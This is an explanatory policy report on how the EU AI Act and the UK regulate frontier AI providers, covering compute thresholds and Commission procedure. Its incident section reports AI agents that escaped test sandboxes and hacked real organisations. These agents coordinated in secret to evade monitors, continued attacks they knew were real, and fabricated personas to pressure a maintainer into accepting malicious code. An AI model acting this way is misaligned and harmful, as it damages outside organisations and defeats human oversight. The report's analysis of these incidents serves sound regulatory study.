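# Governing providers of advanced AI systems in the UK and the EU: model access, transparency and safety requirements

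## Two legal systems and the bodies that run them

The European Union regulates companies that develop the most capable AI models and offer them to customers through the AI Act, a 2024 law that places binding duties on these companies and lets the European Commission enforce them. The United Kingdom has no equivalent law. A government institute there tests new models with the companies' consent, existing regulators police AI within their own sectors, and Parliament is debating whether to legislate. Most of the companies have their headquarters in the United States or China, which complicates regulation for both jurisdictions.

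### Models, providers and products

An AI model is the trained core of an AI product. It is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. ChatGPT, for example, is a product with a GPT model inside it. People in the UK debate usually speak of frontier models, meaning the most capable models at a given time, though the term has no settled legal definition there. The provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name.

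EU law uses a wider term, the general-purpose AI model. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* defines this as a model that shows significant generality, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into various downstream systems. Familiar frontier models easily meet this definition, as do many models that are far from the frontier.

One reason to regulate models, and not only the products people use, is that one model can underlie thousands of products. A hospital may use a model to summarise notes and a bank may use the same model to answer customers, but neither can see how the provider trained it or do much about its capabilities. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations deploying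 their systems, even though those organisations are often weaker and worse placed to prevent harm.

A model can also cause damage before anyone has built a product on it. In 2026, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little human supervision) broke out of a test environment and attacked real companies. A rule that applied only to the hospital or the bank would not have covered this incident.

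Rules about use are still needed because the same model may be harmless when it summarises minutes but unlawful when it ranks job applicants, and no provider can foresee every use. The EU therefore regulates both models and their uses, while the UK has focused almost entirely on use.

### The EU system

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) has one set of rules for AI systems, roughly the products, and a separate chapter for general-purpose models. The rules for systems depend on what the system is for. The model chapter applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, meaning that it first makes the model available there. Article 2 states that this applies wherever the provider is located (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

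That chapter has two tiers, and the lower one covers general-purpose models as a whole. Their providers must keep technical documentation for the regulator, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

The upper tier, which is the relevant one for frontier models, covers models with systemic risk. The Act ties that phrase to the most advanced capabilities and to harm that could spread widely across the EU, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights. Besides meeting all the lower-tier duties, providers of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and then assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also track and report serious incidents, and secure the model and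 the hardware it runs on against intruders.

The duties are so broad that an engineer told to "assess and mitigate" risk would have little idea which tests to run or what result should stop a release. The Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, is meant to fill in the detail. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers of general-purpose models, and a much longer one on safety and security for the upper tier only.

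Signing the Code is voluntary, and a signatory that departs from it breaks the law only if it also fails a duty in the Act. Until formal European standards exist, a provider that follows the Code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, though the Commission can still find a signatory in breach. A provider that refuses to sign has the same duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. The Commission warned in its 2025 guidelines that such providers might receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

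The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act* counted more than 25 signatory companies in 2025, including Amazon, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, oversees these rules. National authorities handle most AI systems, but only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including by imposing fines. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Office. The panel's strongest power is to issue a qualified alert, a formal warning that a model may pose a concrete risk at EU level or may belong in the upper tier. An alert does not oblige anyone to act, but it gives the Commission grounds to open an evaluation.

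The timetable has three dates:

- From 2 August 2025, providers had to meet the duties for any model they newly placed on the market.
- From 2 August 2026, the Commission could enforce those duties.
- By 2 August 2027, providers must bring models that were already on the market before August 2025 into line.

Cleary Gottlieb's *EU AI Act* (2025) sets out the same sequence. For its first year, the chapter was binding, but providers could not be fined for breaching it. Noerr's *Another milestone towards the full applicability of the AI Act* noted at the time that these fines would start only later. The 2027 date probably matters less than it seems, because providers replace their leading models so often that few from before August 2025 will still be near the frontier by then.

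Less than a week before enforcement began, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its best-known effect is to delay most duties for high-risk AI systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that most of these duties, including those for systems that employers use in recruitment, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, while those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices moved to 2 August 2028. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* states that the Omnibus neither suspended nor deferred the duties for general-purpose models.

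The amendments extended the AI Office's authority over these companies. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Office now has exclusive competence over AI systems that a provider builds on its own model, and over AI inside the very large online platforms and search engines. A company that sells a chatbot running on its own model therefore answers to the Office for both the model and the chatbot. The Office will also receive the serious incident reports for those systems. The amendments clarify its powers to inspect remotely and on site, and let it recover its costs when it establishes a breach.

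### The UK system

In the UK, by contrast, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in a written answer of 28 April 2026 that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In practice, the Information Commissioner's Office deals with AI that processes personal data, Ofcom deals with online safety, and other regulators cover their own sectors.

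Narayan had explained the consequences two months earlier, in the evidence session published as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Baroness Chakrabarti asked which UK regulators could block an AI system before its deployment. He could name one obvious case, the conditions on automated decision-making in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Elsewhere, he said, regulators mostly check compliance after release, as they do for other technologies. When asked whether anyone had fully analysed the gaps in AI regulation, he said he had not seen such an analysis. The committee's report in September found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but that no single body co-ordinates their work.

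The AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is the part of the system that looks at models before release. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament on 12 October, reports that it has more than 100 technical specialists. AISI is not a regulator. It has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on the laboratories' goodwill, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out.

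In February Narayan told the human rights committee that AISI's access to unreleased models was unparalleled and that he saw no reason to change its institutional design. By the autumn Anthropic had decided not to submit one of its models, Claude Mythos 5.1, for pre-release testing, and Narayan was telling Parliament about several weeks of work with the laboratories and the US government "to retain access". He said testing of the latest models was under way, but access that depends on such negotiation is weaker than his February answer implied.

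Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's planned laws, repeated the aim without naming a bill. In January 2025 the government agreed with a Commons committee that AI needed its own legislation and said it would shortly publish a consultation, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). A year later a speaker in a House of Lords debate, published on Parallel Parliament (2026), complained that the government had stalled. A new session of Parliament opened in May 2026, and there was still no bill under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham. The next King's Speech is not expected before late 2027, according to the commentary on Mondaq.

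Ministers have not settled on one explanation. On 23 September 2026 Narayan wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Around the same time he told an audience at his party's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain lacks the data centres to build superintelligence (AI that could surpass human control), and that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that this overstated the position. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, which is not the same as a ban. His argument also doesn't cover models that companies train abroad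 and sell to British customers, and most of the debate is about those models.

Alex Sobel, a backbench Labour MP, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, but it lacked the government support that backbench bills usually need to pass.

The legislation that has advanced is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which amends the 2018 network and information systems rules. Those rules cover operators in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, along with some digital services. MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026) lists data centres, managed service providers and critical suppliers among the additions. Organisations with duties under the rules, called regulated persons, would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

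Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that the government introduced the bill on 12 November 2025. It reached the Lords in June 2026, where it gained a clause on incidents involving AI agents. Miller's *Cyber security* reports that MPs debated the amended bill in November. ITPro still called it "upcoming" on 1 December, so it had probably not become law by then. The bill is aimed at organisations that keep essential services running. Developing a frontier model does not by itself make a company a regulated person.

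### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The fullest parliamentary case for going further came on 18 November 2026, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). This cross-party committee of MPs had opened its inquiry in October by questioning former OpenAI and Anthropic employees. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, as the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes. The report identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework:

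1. no definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds
2. no statutory power to obtain access to models
3. no independent verification of safety claims
4. weak controls on training, containment and internal use before release
5. no required safety evidence before release
6. no mandatory incident reporting
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment
8. weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
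9. inadequate liability and redress
10. too little protection for whistleblowers

The companies told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But according to a summary by the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), the evidence showed that they apply different safety thresholds and that each judges whether its own models meet them. The committee proposes an AI Safety and Security Bill and a new statutory regulator, separate from AISI. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result. Its powers would include requiring independent verification, pausing high-risk training and testing, prohibiting deployment and suspending services.

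The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can both evaluate a model and enforce the law against its provider. A plausible reason for separating these roles in Britain is that companies may speak more freely to a tester that cannot punish them. The drawback is that a second body needs scarce technical staff. The timing is also awkward, because the committee wants its bill in the next parliamentary session, which means late 2027 at the earliest if Mondaq's commentary is right about the calendar.

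The government does not appear to have replied formally by early December, although such replies normally come within two months. But its ministers have made their views fairly clear. Burnham called for an international agreement under which people can step in when AI goes wrong, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check their work, and AI serves the public good. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also announced a Cabinet committee on AI and offered companies AISI's help with evaluation. Several of these aims overlap with the ten gaps, but Burnham proposed them as terms for other governments to agree, without any domestic duty to support them.

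Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, was blunter on 6 December. Asked whether the law could force developers to allow independent testing, he said the UK might lose access to frontier models if it did, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. The EU's experience counts somewhat against the broader fear that regulation drives developers away, because Google, OpenAI and others voluntarily signed the Code of Practice. It is weaker evidence about whether compulsory testing in the UK would do so, because the EU is a much larger market and the Commission's enforcement powers were only four months old when Reynolds spoke.

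## The security incidents of 2026

The case for new law in the UK relies heavily on a few incidents that came to light between July and November 2026. In most of them, a company or AISI itself was testing or training a model, and the model acted against real organisations outside the exercise, though nobody had intended an attack.

Many of the tests were cyber evaluations, which resemble the exercises used to train human security staff. The tester gives an AI agent a hacking task, such as finding a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. Testers often switch off the filters that block dangerous activity in a commercial model to find out what the model could do without them. The main protection left is the sandbox, a computing environment with little or no connection to other systems.

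### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers publish and share AI models and datasets. It announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI gave a detailed account in an August technical report. One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The agents were trying to complete a hacking test and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. On 8 July they began bypassing the controls that separated them from the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems that serve Hugging Face's real users, gained administrator-level access to part of them and downloaded four private code repositories.

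Hugging Face's report, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), found that the only customer assets the agents accessed were solutions to two hacking tests, stored in five datasets. That fits OpenAI's explanation that the agents were looking for test answers. But the agents also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and messaging system, so the intrusion was not minor. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that the incident also involved four accounts at four other services.

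The weeks before the break-in matter at least as much to a regulator, because OpenAI had several chances to prevent it:

- In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store. By 26 May some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed an agent doing so.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop.
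- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software store. They took it offline and made repairs.
- On 7 July the tests resumed. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Some of its staff knew about the agents' message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not see its significance. Even after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI first contacted the company only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a day after an alert about agents attacking its own infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents had by then gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

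The first known attempt by an agent to escape its sandbox came in early May, during a spreadsheet task rather than a hacking test. The agent could not open the files it needed because OpenAI had blocked its internet access, so it looked for a way around the block. A rule that covered only tests of dangerous capabilities would have missed this. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends) as of security. If that is right, a stronger sandbox would address only part of the problem.

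Most of this account comes from OpenAI, although it hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate the key findings. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gives a harsher account in a lawsuit filed on 16 November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), the complaint estimates that nearly 700 agents took 17,600 actions against Hugging Face between 9 and 16 July, a longer period than OpenAI gives for the compromise. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents at least 80 times in internal tests and had disclosed only 27 of those cases. Another agent allegedly escaped during training on 20 September, two months after the company began tightening its controls. These are one side's claims, and the figure of 80 depends on what Bonta counts as a loss of control.

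### OpenAI's notices to other organisations

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for other cases. On 1 October it said it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and that Hugging Face was still the most severe case it had found, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the total covers notices sent by 26 September, so it may well have grown since.

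The public cases differ a good deal in seriousness, and not all the incidents were break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI's own description includes models that used internet access in unintended ways and models that, in retrospect, had too few restrictions.

One of the worst incidents occurred in Australia. In September, the Australian government disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to non-public government information, according to *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026). The agent had broken into a public health portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he did not believe it had reached private personal information, but the country's cybersecurity agency had yet to investigate whether other government systems were affected.

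In the United States, agents looking for public information got around security measures on government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. According to LBC's *OpenAI bots attempted to infiltrate US government sites*, OpenAI said that the government data the agents obtained was public anyway. OpenAI also disclosed that agents had moved images uploaded by ChatGPT users to another location. It was unclear where those images ended up.

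In a European case, outside researchers found that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki, using its pages to swap advice on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI later confirmed that its agents were involved. Abdullahi observes in *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* that companies have considerable room to decide which of these events to make public. The public list of incidents therefore depends partly on what companies chose to look for and disclose, and a company with no known incidents may still have had some.

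### Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing, on 23 July, 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found that in six runs, across three incidents, a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, does not name the organisations.

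Anthropic traced all three incidents to the same mistake. The tests ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic test its models. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Models that searched for a fictional target found real ones and treated them as part of the exercise.

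In the most serious incident, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed available for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the package, including one belonging to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

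Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. The models didn't break out of anything, and they had been told that nothing they could reach was real. But this doesn't explain everything they did. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 noted in its written reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet, then convinced itself that it was not. Only the research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign of progress, because the research model was the newest of the three, but admits that three isolated incidents are too few to be confident.

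When Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the three affected organisations and was still trying to contact the third. Neither of the two had noticed the intrusions. Without the review, the three organisations might never have learned of them.

In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked into an outside organisation's systems during a security test. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that gave the model internet access and said the case was similar to those at other AI companies, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026). Meta was still investigating when it confirmed the breach, and its explanation is much less detailed than Anthropic's.

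### AISI's tests of 25 to 28 July

AISI, which tests AI models for the UK government, had an incident in the same month. It was comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them, in 122 runs altogether. In 10 runs, agents took actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised and that targeted real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

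In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can inspect and propose changes to. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were alert. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert.

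Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs. These figures are not reliable as rates because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 unsanctioned actions belonged to a single sustained effort.

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they did not escape from a sandbox. It had also disabled the developers' filters. OpenAI adds that the instructions identified the simulated networks as the target and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain what the agents were allowed to do on the internet. AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models trained to behave well. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task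 look impossible to complete within its intended scope. This mistake can't be the whole explanation for the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

The share of runs that went wrong doesn't show how often agents would go wrong in ordinary use, because the public cannot buy these models in the form that AISI tested and most customers don't ask an agent to break into a network. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked what its models did in the three incidents it disclosed. That may well be true, but the incidents cannot confirm it because those safeguards were off.

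Internet access, on the other hand, is normal. Customers routinely let agents browse the web and use online accounts. AISI's results suggest that training alone did not reliably stop these models from deceiving people when a task proved hard, and that preventing such deception therefore depends a good deal on the filters. This matters wherever a model runs without them, whether inside the company that built it, at a trusted tester, or on the computer of someone who has downloaded an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are available to download) and left the filters out.

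AISI wrote in August that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. That is less reassuring after the September findings of the research group Transluce. Kovacs reports that Transluce found agents probing data providers' websites for weaknesses during routine tasks that involved no hacking exercise. These were not necessarily customers' tasks, so the findings do not show that agents used by the public behave this way. AISI also does not know when its own agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

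### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions to millions of people in Britain, detected a cyberattack on 26 November and took online services down as a precaution. Two days later it confirmed that someone had deliberately tried to gain unauthorised access to its systems, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). Regular payments continued. In early December DWP said that it had no evidence of customer data loss but that the investigation was still active. LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP* reports that the online platforms for universal credit, state pensions and child maintenance were back by 4 December.

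The link to AI comes from the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who told the Liaison Committee of Commons select committee chairs on 30 November that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated that the attackers had used AI tools (LBC, *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*). The government has not identified the attackers, the tools or the methods, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that the government's assessment is not a completed forensic finding. Speed alone would be weak evidence, since attackers have used fast automated tools for years, but investigators may have seen more than Burnham described.

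Burnham also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber threats, had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may reflect victims who have learned to look for AI and report it, but the NCSC describes a marked increase since September. According to IBTimes UK, the NCSC found that the tools made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, but that attackers were still exploiting familiar weaknesses and gained no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked.

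### Three kinds of incident and the rules they support

These events support different rules, and some proposals would have had no effect on some of the cases, although politicians tend to cite the events together as evidence that AI is getting out of hand.

| Kind of incident | Main cases | Rules it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of containment: a model gets past controls meant to hold it | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Security standards for training, testing and internal use; a duty to stop when warning signs appear |
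| Misconfigured testing: the tester leaves open a route that should be closed | Anthropic's three organisations; Meta | Checks on the test environment before each run, including at contractors; live monitoring; a duty to notify those affected |
| Misuse by outsiders: people use a model as a tool for an attack | DWP, provisionally | Controls on who can use a model and what it will help with; protection of model weights; stronger defences at likely targets |

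The Hugging Face case is the best argument for rules that apply before release. OpenAI never intended to sell the model that caused most of the damage, so a law that required safety evidence only at a product's launch would not have applied to it. Whether EU law covers the testing of unreleased models is in dispute.

Misconfigured testing calls for more routine rules, like those that already govern laboratories handling dangerous materials, and they would need to bind whoever runs the test. AISI's incident is closest to this group, even though the internet connection was deliberate, because the testers allowed more than they were monitoring. The incident also complicates the case for giving AISI a legal right to test every frontier model. More testing means more occasions on which a powerful model runs with its filters off, and a government tester can make the same mistakes as a company.

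The DWP attack is currently the weakest basis for rules on providers. Until investigators identify the model, nobody can tell whether its provider could have prevented the attack. If the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own computers, checks on a provider's customers would have made no difference. If they exploited a familiar weakness of the kind the NCSC describes, better security at the department might have helped more than any rule for AI companies. Burnham used the attack to argue that humans must keep control of AI, but from what the government has disclosed so far, the attackers were in control of the AI they used.

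## Deciding which providers and models are covered

A law on advanced AI has to define which companies it binds, and that definition largely determines which incidents it can address. Legislators can select models by the amount of computation used to train them, their capabilities in tests, the harm they could cause, or the sector that uses them.

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest of these to apply, because a company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts and nobody has to run the model to find out. But compute is only a proxy for what the model can do. Capability tests get closer to the real concern, though somebody has to design them, keep them up to date and run them on a model that already exists. Potential harm is what people worry about, but it is so hard to measure in advance that a company and a regulator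 could argue about it for years. A sector test requires no new scientific work, because an energy regulator, for example, already knows who the energy companies are. But a model can do damage without anyone in a listed sector having used it, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recounts that the European Commission's 2021 proposal set duties by application, so software for screening job applicants could face strict rules while a spam filter would not. The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group for which Uuk was writing, warned that August that the draft did not deal with models that serve many applications at once. Member states agreed on some duties for general-purpose systems in late 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared, and negotiators settled on the present two tiers in the final talks in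 December 2023.

The resulting Act combines several tests. It classifies AI systems as high-risk according to their use. For models, it defines systemic risk by potential harm, assigns them to the upper tier by capability, and treats training compute as evidence of capability.

### The EU procedure

A provider first has to work out whether its model is a general-purpose AI model. The Act's definition sets no numerical threshold, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications, abbreviated FLOP) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the compute used to train a model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

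The criterion is only indicative. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even if it falls below the compute threshold. The definition also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which is one source of the dispute over unreleased models. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on its own interpretation.

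The lower tier therefore covers many companies besides the famous laboratories. In August 2026 the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

Article 51 puts a model in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve. To make it workable, the article sets a presumption that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the indicative figure for the lower tier.

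Under Article 52, the provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of knowing that it will, whichever is earlier. Companies reserve computing capacity long before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run begins. A notification can therefore be due before the model exists. The notice gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how the provider calculated it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep counting, because any further training it does on the model, even after release, adds to the same total.

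Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, also proposed notification when a company commits its resources. They wanted more clarity about how certain a company must be that it will cross the threshold. The guidelines set the standard at "reasonably likely", which is still open to some dispute.

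A provider can contest the classification in its notification. It has to show that its model does not match the most advanced ones despite the compute used to train it, using actual or forecast benchmark results and details such as the model's architecture and training data. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards do not help it contest the classification. In the Commission's view, a dangerous model is a model with systemic risk even if it has good filters, and the filters count later, when the provider shows how it has reduced that risk. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, it can reverse its decision when the facts change.

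The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. This power, called designation, matters most for models below the compute threshold. The Commission must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of an upper-tier model, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and the number of users. The annex presumes a high impact on the market when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the research centre, explains that popularity matters because a bias in a model becomes a systemic problem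 when very many people rely on it.

A provider designated in this way takes on the upper-tier duties when the Commission informs it of the decision, and can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can also designate the model of a provider that crossed the compute threshold without notifying it. In that case, the duties apply from the date the model qualified, and the provider risks a fine for failing to notify.

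### A worked example

For a standard language model, the Commission accepts a simple estimate of training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameters afterwards.

By the formula, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on the same data takes 4.5 × 10²⁵, well above it. With this amount of data, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30 per cent. If the true figure for the smaller model were 30 per cent higher than the estimate, it would be 8.2 × 10²⁴, still below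 the threshold.

The total must also include the operations used for later training and for any unpublished text that a model generated for training, even text the provider discarded. Suppose the smaller model generates 30 trillion tokens and its provider trains it further on the best 3 trillion. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so generating these tokens adds 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and the extra training adds about 1.3 × 10²⁴. The total is now roughly 1.2 × 10²⁵, so the provider has to notify.

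The computation needed to train a model depends on its design as well as its size. The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, but many large models use only a fraction of theirs. If the 500-billion-parameter model used 40 billion parameters for each token, training it on the same data would require about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

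A provider can instead estimate the number of operations by multiplying its number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The guidelines' examples assume 50 per cent. At that rate, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would perform 10²⁵ operations in a little over three weeks. That is expensive, but many companies could now do it.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

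Many businesses fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further on their own data. The European Commission treats such a business as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For the 500-billion model, the threshold is a third of 4.5 × 10²⁵, or 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is about 5 trillion tokens of further training. A bank that fine-tuned the model on 10 billion tokens of its own documents would use 3 × 10²² operations, one five-hundredth of the threshold, and would not become a provider. A company that exceeded the threshold would have its own upper-tier model and would have to notify the Commission and meet the safety duties. Its documentation, copyright policy and training summary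 would only need to cover the modification.

Sometimes the modifier does not know how much compute the original took and has no way to estimate it. The guidelines then replace the original's compute with the threshold for its tier, which makes the test much stricter:

| Original model | Modifier becomes a provider above | If the original's compute is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP (5 trillion tokens) | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP (about 80 billion tokens) |
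| 500 billion parameters, 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (5 trillion tokens) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (about 1.1 trillion tokens) |

A business working on the smaller model could thus become a provider after one-sixtieth of the training only because the original developer had kept its figures private, so the business has a good reason to ask for them.

Modification can also lift a model into the upper tier, because the guidelines count the compute behind any parameters that a new model inherits. A company that added 4 × 10²⁴ operations to the smaller model would pass the one-third test, and the combined total of 1.03 × 10²⁵ would put the new model above the threshold.

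The Commission admits that few modifications meet the one-third test at present and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. More seriously, compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) observes that a short round of fine-tuning can remove protections that the original developer trained into a model. That might take a tiny fraction of the original compute. Because the test is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that such a change significantly increased systemic risk and made the modifier a provider, but it could not cite the compute threshold as support.

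### What training compute misses

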